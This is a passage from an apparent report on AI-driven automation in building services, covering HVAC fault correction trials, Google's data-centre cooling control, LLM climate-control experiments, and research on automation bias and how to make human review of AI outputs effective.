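| Forgotten manual override | Returns the setting to automatic | 7 machines at two sites | Approves the correction |
| Wasteful room-temperature setting | Restores the recommended temperature | 9 machines at two sites | Approves the correction |
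| "Hunting", where a valve keeps swinging open and shut | Tests the valve and calculates better controller settings | 1 terminal unit | Starts the process and types in the new settings |
| "Rogue zone", a room that keeps requesting heating or cooling | Ignores some of its requests | 4 AHUs and 211 terminal units in two buildings | Approves the method at the start and reviews it periodically |
| Poorly chosen air pressure in an AHU's ducts | Adjusts the target every five minutes | 2 AHUs and 163 terminal units | Same as for rogue zones |
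| Poorly chosen supply-air temperature | Adjusts the target every five minutes | The same 2 AHUs and 163 terminal units | Same as for rogue zones |

All seven corrections eventually worked, and the team reported no harmful effects. The first two schedule tests failed because BMS products store schedules differently. For example, the supplier found that some start the week on Monday and others on Sunday. Such a mistake could switch off an AHU on a working day, so a correction that works in one building still needs to be tested in the next.

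The hunting test shows how much work a seemingly simple fix can take. Air from one terminal unit was swinging between hot and cool more than 15 times an hour. The software opened the heating valve from 45% to 65%, recorded how the air temperature responded and calculated new controller settings. A facility manager entered the settings by hand, and the swings stopped. The team had to build separate software to manage the test and tried the method on only one unit.

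The Berkeley campus kept the last three corrections after the study, and they had run for more than a year without occupant complaints. They were also more efficient than the old controls, although the study did not measure the savings precisely.

The biggest gap in the evidence is what happens when the software "corrects" something that was not wrong. The tests did not show this because the partners planted the fault in seven of the 11, and the researchers deliberately tested correction separately from detection. The high false-alarm rates in Lin and colleagues' product tests suggest that such mistaken corrections could be common.

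For example, if a manager extends an AHU's hours for an evening event, the software might treat the change as a scheduling error and switch off the cooling halfway through. The supplier's interface lets the manager reject the correction and save the new hours as correct. The design would also let managers turn off the approval step for corrections they trust, though they should probably wait until they have seen how often they reject that kind of correction.

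### Data-centre cooling, from advice to direct control

Google went through a similar change several years earlier. In 2016 it introduced an AI system that recommended ways to cool its data centres with less energy, which operators checked and carried out. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators learned some useful practices from the system, such as spreading the cooling load across more equipment. But they found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort, and asked whether they could get similar savings without doing it by hand.

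By 2018 the AI controlled the cooling directly. Every five minutes it took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how different actions would affect energy use, and sent the action it selected to the data centre. Google used eight safeguards. The AI discarded actions it had low confidence in and checked the rest against limits set by the operators, and the local control system checked them again against its own limits. Google also monitored the system continuously and kept the cloud software in constant contact with the plant. If the AI broke a limit, the system automatically switched to a neutral state, and the transfer was gradual to avoid sudden changes. The ordinary control rules remained as a backup, and operators could take over at any time.

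Google also restricted the AI to a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed, giving up some savings for safety. The improvement in cooling efficiency still grew from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. Google reported these figures itself and compared the AI with past performance, so changes in weather or equipment could explain part of the gain. Data centres are easier to control than most buildings because their demand for cooling is fairly steady.

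*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes tests of a similar method in ordinary buildings, run with the building-controls company Trane. One site was a university cooling plant, and the other was a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The AI and Trane's usual controller ran each plant on alternate days, a much fairer test than comparing against past years. With the AI in control, the plant used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other.

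*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the AI met the comfort limits about as often as Trane's controller, but treats the work as two field experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout.

At each step in the trials, the AI considered 100,000 permitted combinations of settings, discarded those it predicted would break a limit on the plant's readings, and usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use. It could guarantee never to request chilled water at a forbidden temperature, but not the water's actual temperature, which depended on the weather, the load and the accuracy of its prediction. Engineers sometimes had to adjust the limits by hand. The BMS also ran its own safety checks and could change a command before it reached the equipment.

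The AI occasionally favoured an option with an uncertain effect in order to learn from the result. This improves later predictions, but an owner should agree to it beforehand and may want to forbid it in a hospital.

### The office trial with a language model

*Office-in-the-Loop* (Sawada, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025) tested an LLM, GPT-4, for climate control in a 322-square-metre office in Yokohama. The model received room temperatures, outdoor conditions, estimated power use and comfort ratings from the staff. Every two hours it chose a temperature for each of seven heating and cooling units, or turned the unit off. Electricity use was 47.9% lower than with the building's usual setting of 23°C, and measured discomfort was 26.4% lower.

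The 47.9% result is weaker evidence about automatic control than it seems, because a person entered every setting by hand and operators double-checked that the temperatures were safe. Neubauer and colleagues report that the trial lasted about 7.5 weeks, but that includes a gap of more than two weeks between the two test periods. The version that produced the 47.9% ran on only 13 days, all in winter.

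The comparison also favored the LLM because the baseline held the whole office at 23°C, while the LLM often chose about 20°C or turned units off. A cheap programmable thermostat could do much of that, but the researchers did not test one, so the result doesn't show how much of the saving required an LLM. The saving remained after they allowed for outdoor temperature and the number of people present, so the weather is unlikely to explain it.

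A second version also received a description of where people were sitting and saved 35%. Without this information, the LLM could turn off the heating in an occupied area if nobody there had sent a comfort rating. Some of the extra saving may have come from not heating areas where people were cold but didn't report it, and the comfort score wouldn't include their discomfort either.

GPT-4's answers also varied when the researchers repeated the same request, so they ran it ten times, used the most common answer, and limited every temperature to between 18°C and 26°C. In later tests on the stored data, some newer models gave much more consistent answers when asked to justify each temperature from the readings. Today's models are far stronger than any of these, but the 18°C limit is still necessary.

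### Agents on the market in 2026

Suppliers now sell this kind of automation. In June, Noda (2026) announced general availability of AI agents for commercial buildings, which it said find and fix problems "without requiring human intervention". Noda reports on its website that customers carry out fixes at twice the previous rate because the AI puts the most valuable ones first, which suggests that people still do much of the fixing. Noda got this figure by comparing each building with its own past. A buyer would also want to know how often someone had to undo a change the agents made.

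Honeywell's agents were still in pilot use. MIT has chosen a narrower task. It plans to connect heating and cooling in about 160 classrooms to the live timetable, so that empty rooms use less energy, and to extend AI-based control to several whole buildings. If the timetable is wrong, a class may sit in a cold room for a while, but the problem is easy to notice and correct.

### Four levels of responsibility

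Neubauer and colleagues divide the use of LLMs in heating and cooling into four levels of responsibility, which also work for other AI tools. The right-hand column lists tasks in the example portfolio for each level.

| Level | Suitable task |
|---|---|
| The model advises and a person decides | Taking a lift out of service |
| The model produces something and a person reviews it before use | A work order to replace a part |
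| The model acts alone where little is at stake | An office temperature between 20°C and 23°C |
| The model acts alone where safety is at stake | None; smoke ventilation would belong here |

A work order can belong to either of the two middle levels. An order to replace a motor commits the firm to a large bill, so the facilities manager should review it. An order to inspect an AHU costs only £200 in the example, so the firm could let the tool book up to five inspections a week and send any others to the manager. If a faulty update then flagged all 40 AHUs, the firm would lose at most £1,000 that week instead of £8,000. Unlike the unapproved bypass in the failure analysis, this limit would be agreed and have a named owner.

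Stopping a lift as a precaution could trap passengers between floors or leave a wheelchair user stranded upstairs. The lift has its own safety devices for emergencies, which don't depend on a prediction. The predictive tool should therefore advise a lift engineer, who can decide whether to take the lift out of service and how to do it safely.

Smoke ventilation already works automatically, because nobody has time to approve it during a fire. It should follow fixed logic that fire engineers have designed and tested. An AI tool can report that a smoke damper failed its last test, but it shouldn't control when the damper opens.

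None of the 66 studies in the review placed an LLM at the highest level, and only four placed one at the level below. The boundary between these two levels is somewhat unclear. Neubauer and colleagues count switching equipment on and off in sequence as high-risk, yet the AI in Luo and colleagues' trials did this in occupied buildings, though it wasn't an LLM and the BMS checked its commands. The risk of a task therefore depends partly on what checks the AI's commands before they reach the equipment.

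### Conditions for automatic action

Automatic action is much easier to defend if the firm can undo it before anyone suffers. Restoring the previous temperature setting takes seconds, but it won't repair a pipe that froze overnight or save medicines that got too warm. Commands are usually easy to reverse, so the firm should ask how quickly it can reverse their effects.

The limits also have to be independent of the model. If the same AI chooses a temperature and judges whether it is safe, one error can affect both the choice and the check. For any LLM that does more than advise, Neubauer and colleagues want software that blocks forbidden commands, a fixed fallback controller and separate sensors that check the result. They found none of these in the prototypes they reviewed.

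The fallback has to work when the connection fails. At the Berkeley campus, the FDD software sent the BMS a "heartbeat" signal, and if the signal stopped, the BMS returned to its old control sequence. The supplier in the same study sent commands from the cloud, so it added two other protections. Its device checked that a setting had not changed since the diagnosis, and commands expired if they arrived too late. Otherwise, a correction from Friday evening might take effect on Monday morning.

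Operators need an override that the software can't cancel, but one of the seven Berkeley corrections exists to cancel forgotten overrides. The software may be unable to distinguish an override that someone forgot last month from one that a technician set an hour ago to keep a fan off during a repair. The technician should also isolate the fan's power, but the firm should still require a reason and an end time for each override, and let the software release only those that have expired.

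Finally, the software should make changes slowly. The supply-air correction lowered the temperature target by 0.06°C every five minutes for each request from a room. A single mistaken request would take almost three hours to lower the target by 2°C, which gives staff some time to react. But they may not notice such small steps, so the target also needs a fixed minimum.

### Liability, lost skills and hidden faults

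The owners and operators whom Pritoni and colleagues interviewed worried about who would be accountable for remote changes, especially in military and healthcare buildings. They also expected many owners to be reluctant to hand control to another company. If a supplier's software changes a setting at night and a pharmacy overheats, the supplier may blame the limits set for the software, and the firm that set them may blame the software.

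The interviewees suggested making every action visible, requiring approval at first and starting with owners who already know FDD well. One advantage of automatic correction is that it logs each change, whereas a technician may alter a setting without telling anyone. A log can help establish what happened, but the contract has to specify who pays. The firm should also tell its insurer before it removes the approval step, because lawyers have already suggested excluding unsupervised AI from indemnity policies.

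Write access also gives an intruder more power over the building. The Berkeley campus kept its FDD server inside a protected internal network. The supplier's data-collection device made only outgoing connections to a specified address, so nobody could contact it directly from the internet. Owners should expect at least these protections from a product that can change their settings.

Loss of skill is harder to deal with. Operators who take over only when the software fails get little practice, and the failures they face are likely to be unusual. Google's operators did learn from the AI, but Gamble and Gao describe a period when the operators still carried out its advice themselves. Routine faults are also useful training for junior technicians. Gray (2026), in *AI-Driven Buildings Are Coming*, reports from an industry panel that autonomous buildings might reduce emergency calls without reducing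 contractors' jobs. Contractors would still get less practice with emergencies, even if they kept their jobs.

None of these trials measured operators' skills, so the size of the problem is unknown. As a partial remedy, a firm could run its plant on the ordinary controls for one day a month to keep staff in practice. Luo and colleagues did this on alternate days to measure savings. Doing it monthly would give up only about a thirtieth of the energy saving, and would also provide a regular comparison between the automation and the ordinary controls.

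Automatic action can also hide a fault without repairing it. A rogue zone often has a physical cause, such as a leaking heating valve. When the software ignores the room's requests, the rest of the building runs better, but the valve still leaks and the people in that room may still be uncomfortable. The Berkeley design made logging the ignored requests optional. A firm should make logging compulsory and have the software open a work order if it has ignored the same room's requests for, say, a week.

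Automatic control can also hide faults from predictive maintenance tools. Suppose a fan's belt is slipping and the controls speed up the motor to keep the air pressure normal. A tool that checks only the pressure will give no warning until the belt breaks. The firm should give the tool the motor speed as well. It should also repeat the silent test after turning on automatic control, because the building behaved differently during the earlier readings.

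## Do human reviewers catch the tool's errors?

A named professional makes a tool safer only by noticing its errors, and the case for automatic action depends on the claim that people often miss them. Researchers have studied whether people notice such errors for about four decades, mostly outside construction. Their results vary a lot, probably because reviewers differ in how much they can see beyond the tool's output.

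Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its failure to flag a problem, without enough checking. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026), a theoretical paper on AI in safety engineering, cites research that attributes this bias to how human attention works, not to carelessness. If so, telling staff to be careful won't help much. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) describes an experiment in which people classified patterns of dark and light cells. On the cases where the AI gave wrong advice, people made errors 4% of the time without the AI, 35% with it, and 32% with it and a warning that it could be wrong. The warning made more difference in a later phase, when the error rate was 24% without the warning and 15% with it.

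### Accepting a wrong output

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a breast-screening experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Experience helped, but very experienced radiologists still dropped from 82.3% to 45.5%.

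Other studies of experts found smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, and to repeat the task with AI help at least two weeks later. The AI improved their performance overall, but experts abandoned correct estimates because of wrong AI advice at a rate of about 7%, similar to the 6% to 11% in earlier medical research. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), misleading advice reduced accuracy from 51% to 44% on a professional dermatology task, and from 51% to 34% on an art task for non-experts.

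In the art task, people who did best when the AI was wrong tended to do worse when it was right. Some of them probably distrusted all of its advice, so doing well when it was wrong doesn't show that they could tell good advice from bad.

In the example portfolio, a reviewer's cheapest mistake is accepting a wrong "likely to fail" prediction, which costs a £200 visit during which the technician discovers the error. Errors in cost estimates and document summaries are riskier because no site visit follows to expose them. *The human factor in AI-assisted decision making* (Kivlehan, 2026) quotes Claire Hookham, an academic, who gives the example of automatically generated valuation reports with subtle inaccuracies that look convincing.

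### Trusting silence

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, studied how well people catch defects that a usually reliable machine misses. Forty-two students looked for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and the others received boards that a robot appeared to have checked and marked. The robot's marks were perfect for the first three-quarters of the session, and then it missed five defects. People who worked after the robot found an average of 3.3 of the five, while those who worked alone found 4.2.

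Both groups looked at almost all of each board, took their time and rated their own effort as high, so a supervisor watching them would have seen no problem. Cymek and colleagues think the students who worked with the robot paid less attention to the boards as they looked at them. A drop in attention like this is hard to measure and probably hard for the person to notice.

Radiologists in another experiment did much better. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in X-rays with an AI tool that, on its own, detected 71.4% of the images with lesions. The radiologists detected 90.4%, so they clearly didn't assume an image was free of lesions just because the tool hadn't flagged it. They knew that a missed lesion is worse than a false alarm, and they could check the X-ray themselves.

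A surveyor reading the Monday list for the example portfolio has no equivalent of the X-ray. Site-safety cameras fall in between, because the supervisor could look at the site but may stop doing so. CMAA, the American construction managers' association, warns that relying too much on automated alerts can make supervisors less vigilant.

### Losing vigilance when errors are rare

People are worse at finding things that are rare. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) explain in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that when targets are rare, people can mostly still tell a target from its background, but demand more evidence before they report one. Earlier studies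 found similar patterns in radiologists and airport security officers, so professional training doesn't seem to prevent the effect.

People can also miss rare targets because their attention drifts. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of 60 people, with targets in either 10% or 50% of images, and concludes that mind wandering was the main reason people missed the rarer targets.

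In the example portfolio, 12 of the 2,805 "no warning" outputs are wrong (about 0.4%), which makes these errors rarer than the targets in most of these experiments. The reviewer also gets feedback, because each week without problems confirms that approving the list was right. Caruso and colleagues describe studies in which people became more reluctant to report rare targets only when they received feedback on their answers. A more accurate tool makes this problem worse, because a reviewer who sees one error a year has less reason to look for errors than one who sees an error every week.

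### Anchoring on the output seen first

Anchoring means giving too much weight to the first piece of information one receives. Researchers often measure the pull of advice as:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a quantity surveyor estimates a façade repair at £100,000, sees the tool's figure of £140,000 and settles on £120,000, the surveyor has moved £20,000 across a £40,000 gap, so the weight of advice is 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues report that people typically move about 30% of the way towards advice, while GPs who used an AI tool to assess cancer risk moved about 54%. In Rosbach and colleagues' own experiment, which used a related statistical method, the AI's figure had nearly as much influence as the expert's first estimate, and more under time pressure.

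Moving an estimate halfway towards the advice is sensible if the advice is good and independent. But a surveyor who sees the £140,000 figure before measuring anything has no estimate of their own to combine with it.

Lists can have the same effect as numbers. Siddique argues that an engineer who starts from an AI-generated list of hazards will spend most of their effort, an estimated 60% to 70%, checking the hazards on it, which leaves less time for those the AI missed. The argument is based on a mathematical model built on earlier psychology, not an experiment, but it is a good reason for a team to write its own failure-mode table before asking an LLM for missing rows.

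AI advice may also discourage people from admitting that they can't tell. In one of the studies in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people without AI declined to answer 44% of the time. Access to an AI tool nearly eliminated such replies, even though all the tool's answers were wrong. A reviewer checking a lift marked "no warning" will often be right to say that they can't tell from the list.

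### How far this carries over to buildings

There is little direct evidence from construction. *Cognitive and behavioral markers for human detection error in AI-assisted bridge inspection* (Dalilian and Nembhard, 2024) simulated a drone inspection with either no AI or an AI that was right 80% of the time. Vigilance and how people scanned the images affected performance, and some gaze patterns were associated with a higher chance of missing something important. This supports the idea that the psychology applies to inspectors, but it doesn't give firms an error rate to plan with.

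Murata and colleagues worry that inspectors can't anticipate when the AI will fail on a surface with unfamiliar stains or texture. Their *Bridge Inspection Support Framework Incorporating Human Reliability* therefore limits the AI to showing possible cracks in a concrete deck, while inspectors keep doing the close visual examination that Japan relies on every five years.

There is also good evidence that the laboratory results overstate automation bias among experts. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that showed automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing their own kind of work found much weaker evidence of bias or none. The mammogram experiment is an exception,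 but its AI was wrong 30% of the time after a perfect start, which would be unusual for a real product.

A lift engineer who inspects a lift after a warning resembles those experts. The engineer has the machine, instruments and a professional stake in the answer, and will probably notice if the warning is false. The same engineer could be a nearly useless reviewer when reading a list of "no warning" outputs at a desk. That task is much closer to the conditions in which people do badly, because errors are very rare and there is almost nothing to check.

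### What makes oversight effective

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) uses four conditions for effective oversight, taken from earlier research. The overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, self-control (which an exhausted person lacks) and the motivation to do the job properly. In the example portfolio, a surveyor who can't send anyone to a lift without the client's approval may not meet the first condition, however good their judgement is.

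Without such conditions, a review can do harm by making everyone else feel safe. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn of an illusion of control when people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means. They also distinguish the person who checks individual outputs from the person who looks for patterns over weeks and can have the system changed. The firm needs both, because a single Monday's list won't show that warnings have halved since the last software update.

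Review time is easier to specify. Samsami, in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) on Construction Projects*, argues that a firm should quantify its review capacity relative to the volume of output. For the portfolio, one engineer with an hour a week to review 60 outputs has one minute for each, which is enough to see whether data arrived and glance at a graph. If the firm took on ten times as many machines and kept the same hour, the engineer would have six seconds for each output, and the firm could still call this "human review" in its policy.

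Even with more time, reviewers need not check everything. Faas and colleagues gave experts 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline cases and the AI's known weaknesses. These small workshops examined the experts' experience and didn't measure how many errors they caught, but the approach they preferred makes sense for a firm that already has a failure-mode table.

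Reviewers need to be competent in the specific task they are reviewing. In *Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025), wrong AI output made people worse at finding defects in video games, but detailed information about what to look for offset part of the harm. Rosbach and colleagues found that more experienced pathologists depended less on the AI. People who felt more confident while using it depended on it more, so a reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to their competence.

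Screen design also affects whether reviewers correct errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's suggestion when doing so took extra effort. If approving a warning takes one click and rejecting it requires a paragraph of reasons, a busy manager will approve too many. The firm could require one short reason for either choice. Incentives matter too. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) found that changing people's incentives significantly reduced their overreliance on AI. A manager whose only target is to clear the list by ten o'clock has an incentive to approve everything on it.

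### Judging first, explanations and confidence scores

Asking reviewers to judge before they see the tool's output could reduce anchoring. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people interpreted X-rays and then saw the AI's decision. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was correct and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong, or by 9.6 points among students. Judging first therefore didn't remove automation bias. The losses were far smaller than in the mammogram experiment, but the tasks were too different to attribute this to the order alone.

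The drawback is that the reviewer does the whole job without the tool's help. A building surveyor could reasonably do this for a sample of façade photographs or for a critical beam, but not for 5,000 photographs. In maintenance it can take little extra time, because a technician who is servicing a lift anyway can write down its condition before looking at the tool's output.

Explaining the AI's output to reviewers sometimes helps them catch its errors and sometimes does not. Senoner and colleagues also ran an experiment at a Siemens electronics factory, where workers each checked 200 product images, making 9,600 assessments in total. All the workers saw a reference picture and a quality score from 0 to 100, and some also saw a heatmap of where the AI located the possible defect. Workers with only the score overruled 86.4% of the wrong AI predictions, while those with the heatmap overruled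 96.9% and were no slower.

Heatmaps didn't help the radiologists catch errors. The radiologists overruled 57.7% of wrong predictions when they saw only the score and 50.8% when they also saw the heatmap. Their overall accuracy still improved, because the heatmap made them more likely to follow correct predictions. A factory worker can look at the marked spot and see whether a component is missing, but a shadow on a lung is harder to interpret. Explanations in words may help even less. *From Text to Trust* (2025) found that LLM-written analyses didn't significantly change accuracy or overreliance among people predicting incomes and reoffending.

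An explanation therefore seems useful when the reviewer can quickly check it against something real. "Supply air has been 3 degrees below mixed air since Tuesday" is a good explanation for an AHU warning because a technician can check it at the unit with a thermometer. "Abnormal pattern detected, high confidence" gives the technician nothing to test.

Confidence scores on their own are disappointing. The Siemens workers who had only the score made the results worse. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their success rates on good and defective products, was 88.6%, while the AI alone achieved 95.6%. Another approach is to hide the AI's output when its confidence is low. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that this reduced the harm to clinicians' decisions overall but increased false negatives. If the example firm tried this, it would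 have to treat a machine with a blank result as unchecked, because staff could easily assume the machine was healthy.

### Second reviewers, planted errors and rotation

Two people who each independently find 70% of faults should together find 91% (1 − 0.3²). *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy* (Cymek, 2024) tested this kind of double-checking with people searching noisy images for a rare letter. People working alone found 40% of the targets. Pairs who couldn't see each other's results found 71%, slightly more than the 64% expected from two independent people. They also raised nearly twice as many false alarms.

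Second inspectors who could see a reliable first inspector's marks spent about seven seconds on each image, compared with nearly nine for first inspectors. Pairs still found 67% of the targets in the final part of the test, so showing the marks did little harm to their combined result. The second person's effort dropped much more in earlier studies where people had other tasks at the same time, as facilities managers nearly always do.

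A second reviewer is clearly worthwhile for a fire-safety clause or a structural crack. In predictive maintenance, though, two people who read the same list can miss the same errors. If a sensor has drifted, neither can tell from the list, and the 91% calculation no longer applies. The second person should check different evidence, such as readings from a hand-held vibration meter.

Planted errors can keep reviewers alert and measure how well they detect errors. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues asked 102 students to look for a T among Ls when only 10% of the displays contained one. Adding 50 displays with known targets and feedback improved detection of the real targets without increasing false alarms. The benefit depended on how closely the planted targets resembled the real ones. Airports in many countries similarly project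 fake weapons into X-ray images of bags, and US screeners whose monthly performance falls below a standard must retrain.

The example firm could take the readings from the week before a past AHU breakdown, label them "no warning" and add them to the reviewer's list. It should also plant dead data feeds and swapped labels, since practice with one kind of error may not help with another. Someone must remove the planted entries before anyone acts on them. If the reviewer's screen shows only the words "no warning", even the best engineer will fail the test, and the firm will have learned that its review can't work.

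The evidence for rotating reviewers is more indirect. In Cymek's experiment without shared marks, the average time per image fell from 8.8 to 6.9 seconds within about an hour, though the number of targets found didn't fall significantly. Mind wandering is another reason to keep sessions short. But these studies didn't test swapping reviewers, and rotation can replace somebody who knows the machines with somebody who doesn't. It is probably worth trying for people who watch site cameras or review hundreds of photographs, but it has little to offer someone who spends an hour a week on 60 outputs.

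### The arithmetic of dip samples

Dip samples, the random checks that RICS requires for high-volume work, have no prescribed size. If a share p of the outputs is wrong and someone checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one error is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table shows how many outputs a firm must check for a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Outputs to check |
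|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.4% (the portfolio's 12 misses in 2,805) | About 620 |

The last figure is adjusted because the sample would be a large part of the year's output. Without that adjustment, it would be about 700.

Dip samples work well for a tool that is wrong fairly often, provided the checker can recognise an error. If 5% of document summaries contain a mistake, a firm that compares 59 of them with the originals will very probably find one. In the portfolio, checking 59 "no warning" outputs would have only about a 22% chance of finding a miss. If the technician recognised a coming failure only half the time, the chance would be about 12%.

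A sample with no errors is therefore very weak evidence that the tool works. If the tool broke and marked every machine "no warning" all year, it would miss all 60 failures, but a random check of 59 outputs would still find none of them about 30% of the time.

A larger sample would be impractical. At £200 per visit, 620 visits would cost £124,000, more than twice the £57,000 that the tool saves in a year. Working backwards from the year's 60 breakdowns would be much cheaper and would reveal all 12 misses in about a day of desk work, but too late to prevent those breakdowns.

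The firm can also target its checks at outputs that scored just below the warning threshold. Suppose half the misses were among the 280 highest-scoring "no warning" outputs. Checking 59 of those 280 would find at least one miss about 76% of the time. But such a sample can't be used to estimate the error rate for all outputs, and it won't find a machine whose sensor has failed but whose score looks normal, so the firm should also keep a small random sample.

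### Why routine inspections should continue

A reviewer cannot confirm that a lift is safe just by reading "no warning", and no affordable spot check can show that such outputs are safe to rely on. A firm that cancels an inspection because a person has reviewed the output is relying on the tool alone. Firms should therefore keep the fixed inspection dates set in the failure analysis.

Routine visits also provide good independent information about the tool. Suppose technicians service each lift monthly and each AHU quarterly, for a total of 400 visits a year. If the visits fall at random and the technicians can recognise a coming failure, there is about an 80% chance that at least one visit will catch a coming failure that the tool missed. The firm has already paid for these visits, so the only extra work is for technicians to record the machine's condition before they see the tool's output.

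If the firm lengthens the service interval for office AHUs, it would be wise to start with half of them and compare breakdowns after a year. With only 40 units the comparison would be rough, but it could reveal a serious problem before the firm reduces visits to the rest.

### Who should review what

The choice of reviewer should depend on who can check the output against something else, and on what happens if it is wrong.

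| Output | Reviewer | What to check it against |
|---|---|---|
| AHU "likely to fail" | Maintenance technician | Measurements at the machine |
| AHU "no warning" | Controls engineer, for data faults and scores near the threshold | Raw readings and recent repairs |
| Lift "likely to fail" | Lift engineer | An inspection of the lift |
| Lift "no warning" | Nobody can clear it from a desk | Inspections on fixed dates |
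| Cost estimate | Quantity surveyor | Their own measurement of the most expensive items, made first |
| Cracks marked in façade photographs | Building surveyor | Photographs marked without the tool, and a close inspection of critical parts |
| Summary of fire-safety clauses | Fire engineer, with a second reader | The original document |

The named surveyor whom RICS requires can still accept responsibility for all of this. For lifts, the surveyor can probably help most by making sure that a lift engineer does the checking and has the authority to order a repair.

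Junior staff can check that data arrived and that labels match. They shouldn't be the only reviewers of anything dangerous, because less experienced people were easier to mislead in both the mammogram and X-ray studies. They would learn more by recording their own judgement first and then comparing it with an engineer's.

### How to tell whether a review is working

A signature on every list doesn't show that anyone checked the lists for errors. The number of outputs a reviewer rejects isn't much better evidence, because a reviewer who never rejects anything may have a very good tool or may not be checking its outputs.

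The firm can distinguish between these by planting errors. If a reviewer catches 14 of 20, the true catch rate is probably between 46% and 88%. That is imprecise but enough to identify a reviewer who catches almost nothing. The firm should also count how often the reviewer rejects correct outputs. Otherwise it will reward the kind of suspicion that, in the art task, helped people only when the AI was wrong.

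The tool and reviewer together should also do better than the tool alone, a test that the Siemens workers given only a score would have failed. In the portfolio, each false alarm that the facilities manager cancels saves a £200 visit. Cancelling a real warning also saves £200 but leads to a £2,000 loss, for a net cost of £1,800. To save the firm money, the manager must cancel more than nine false alarms for every real warning cancelled. The tool produces only about three false alarms for each real warning, so a manager who can't tell them apart would lose money by cancelling at random and should send the technician every time.

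## Does a warning reach someone who can act on it?

A correct warning is useless if it goes only to someone who is on holiday or has no authority to send an engineer. The Paris system texted the one manager who could order a visit, but it produced only four alerts in 45 days, far fewer than most building software produces.

### How many faults the software reports

The best figures come from Crowe, Chen and colleagues' *Empirical Analysis of the Prevalence of HVAC Faults in Commercial Buildings* (2023). They collected fault reports on more than 60,000 pieces of heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC) equipment from six fault detection and diagnostics (FDD) suppliers and one large building owner. Most of the equipment was air handling units (AHUs) or room terminal units. For 90% of the buildings, the reports covered at least a year.

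The suppliers all named faults differently, and one dataset alone had 1,105 names. The researchers matched 1,563 names by hand to 182 standard ones. Then they recorded which faults the software had reported for each machine on each day, so a fault that lasted an hour counted the same as one that lasted all day.

On an average day, 40% of the AHUs and 30% of the terminal units had at least one reported fault. The average building had 245 different faults a month, counting each fault once per machine. *What We Learned From Analyzing 18 Million Rows* (Crowe, Chen and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper on the same data, found that the middle half of the buildings had between 27 and 274. None of these figures includes boilers, chillers or lifts.

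At these rates, 16 of the example portfolio's 40 AHUs would have a reported fault on any given day, and the AHUs would produce about 120 different faults a month. The predictive-maintenance tool adds about 16 warnings a month. If the firm sends one message for each fault and each warning to the same inbox, only about 12% of the messages will come from the predictive tool.

Most of these faults don't mean a machine is about to stop. The most common AHU fault was a supply-air temperature that did not match its target, which appeared on 55% of the units at some point. The cause may be outside the unit, for example in the chilled-water supply.

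Many faults also last a long time. For each fault on each machine, the researchers calculated:

percent time faulted = 100 × days on which the software reported the fault ÷ days monitored

AHUs that had a supply-air humidity fault at least once had it 43% of the time on average, the highest figure for any AHU fault. For three kinds of terminal-unit fault, including faulty carbon dioxide sensors, the average was above 50%. These averages leave out machines that never had the fault, so they don't mean that a typical humidity sensor is faulty 43% of the time.

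Crowe and colleagues don't know why staff left these faults alone. Perhaps the staff thought the faults were harmless, couldn't afford the repair, or never saw the report. Some of the faults may not have existed, since the study counted what the software reported and did not verify each one. A sensor that nobody ever installed, like the 27 in Ebrahimifakhar and colleagues' study, could appear faulty every day until someone corrected the software. The sample may not represent US buildings, because owners who pay for FDD may look after their buildings better than average.

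### What happens to the alerts

Balaji, Weibel and Agarwal (2016), in *Managing Commercial HVAC Systems*, interviewed ten people who ran, serviced or advised on buildings in the US, mostly at universities. One interviewee showed them more than 100,000 alerts that she would never catch up with. Reading them at a minute each would take about 42 forty-hour weeks.

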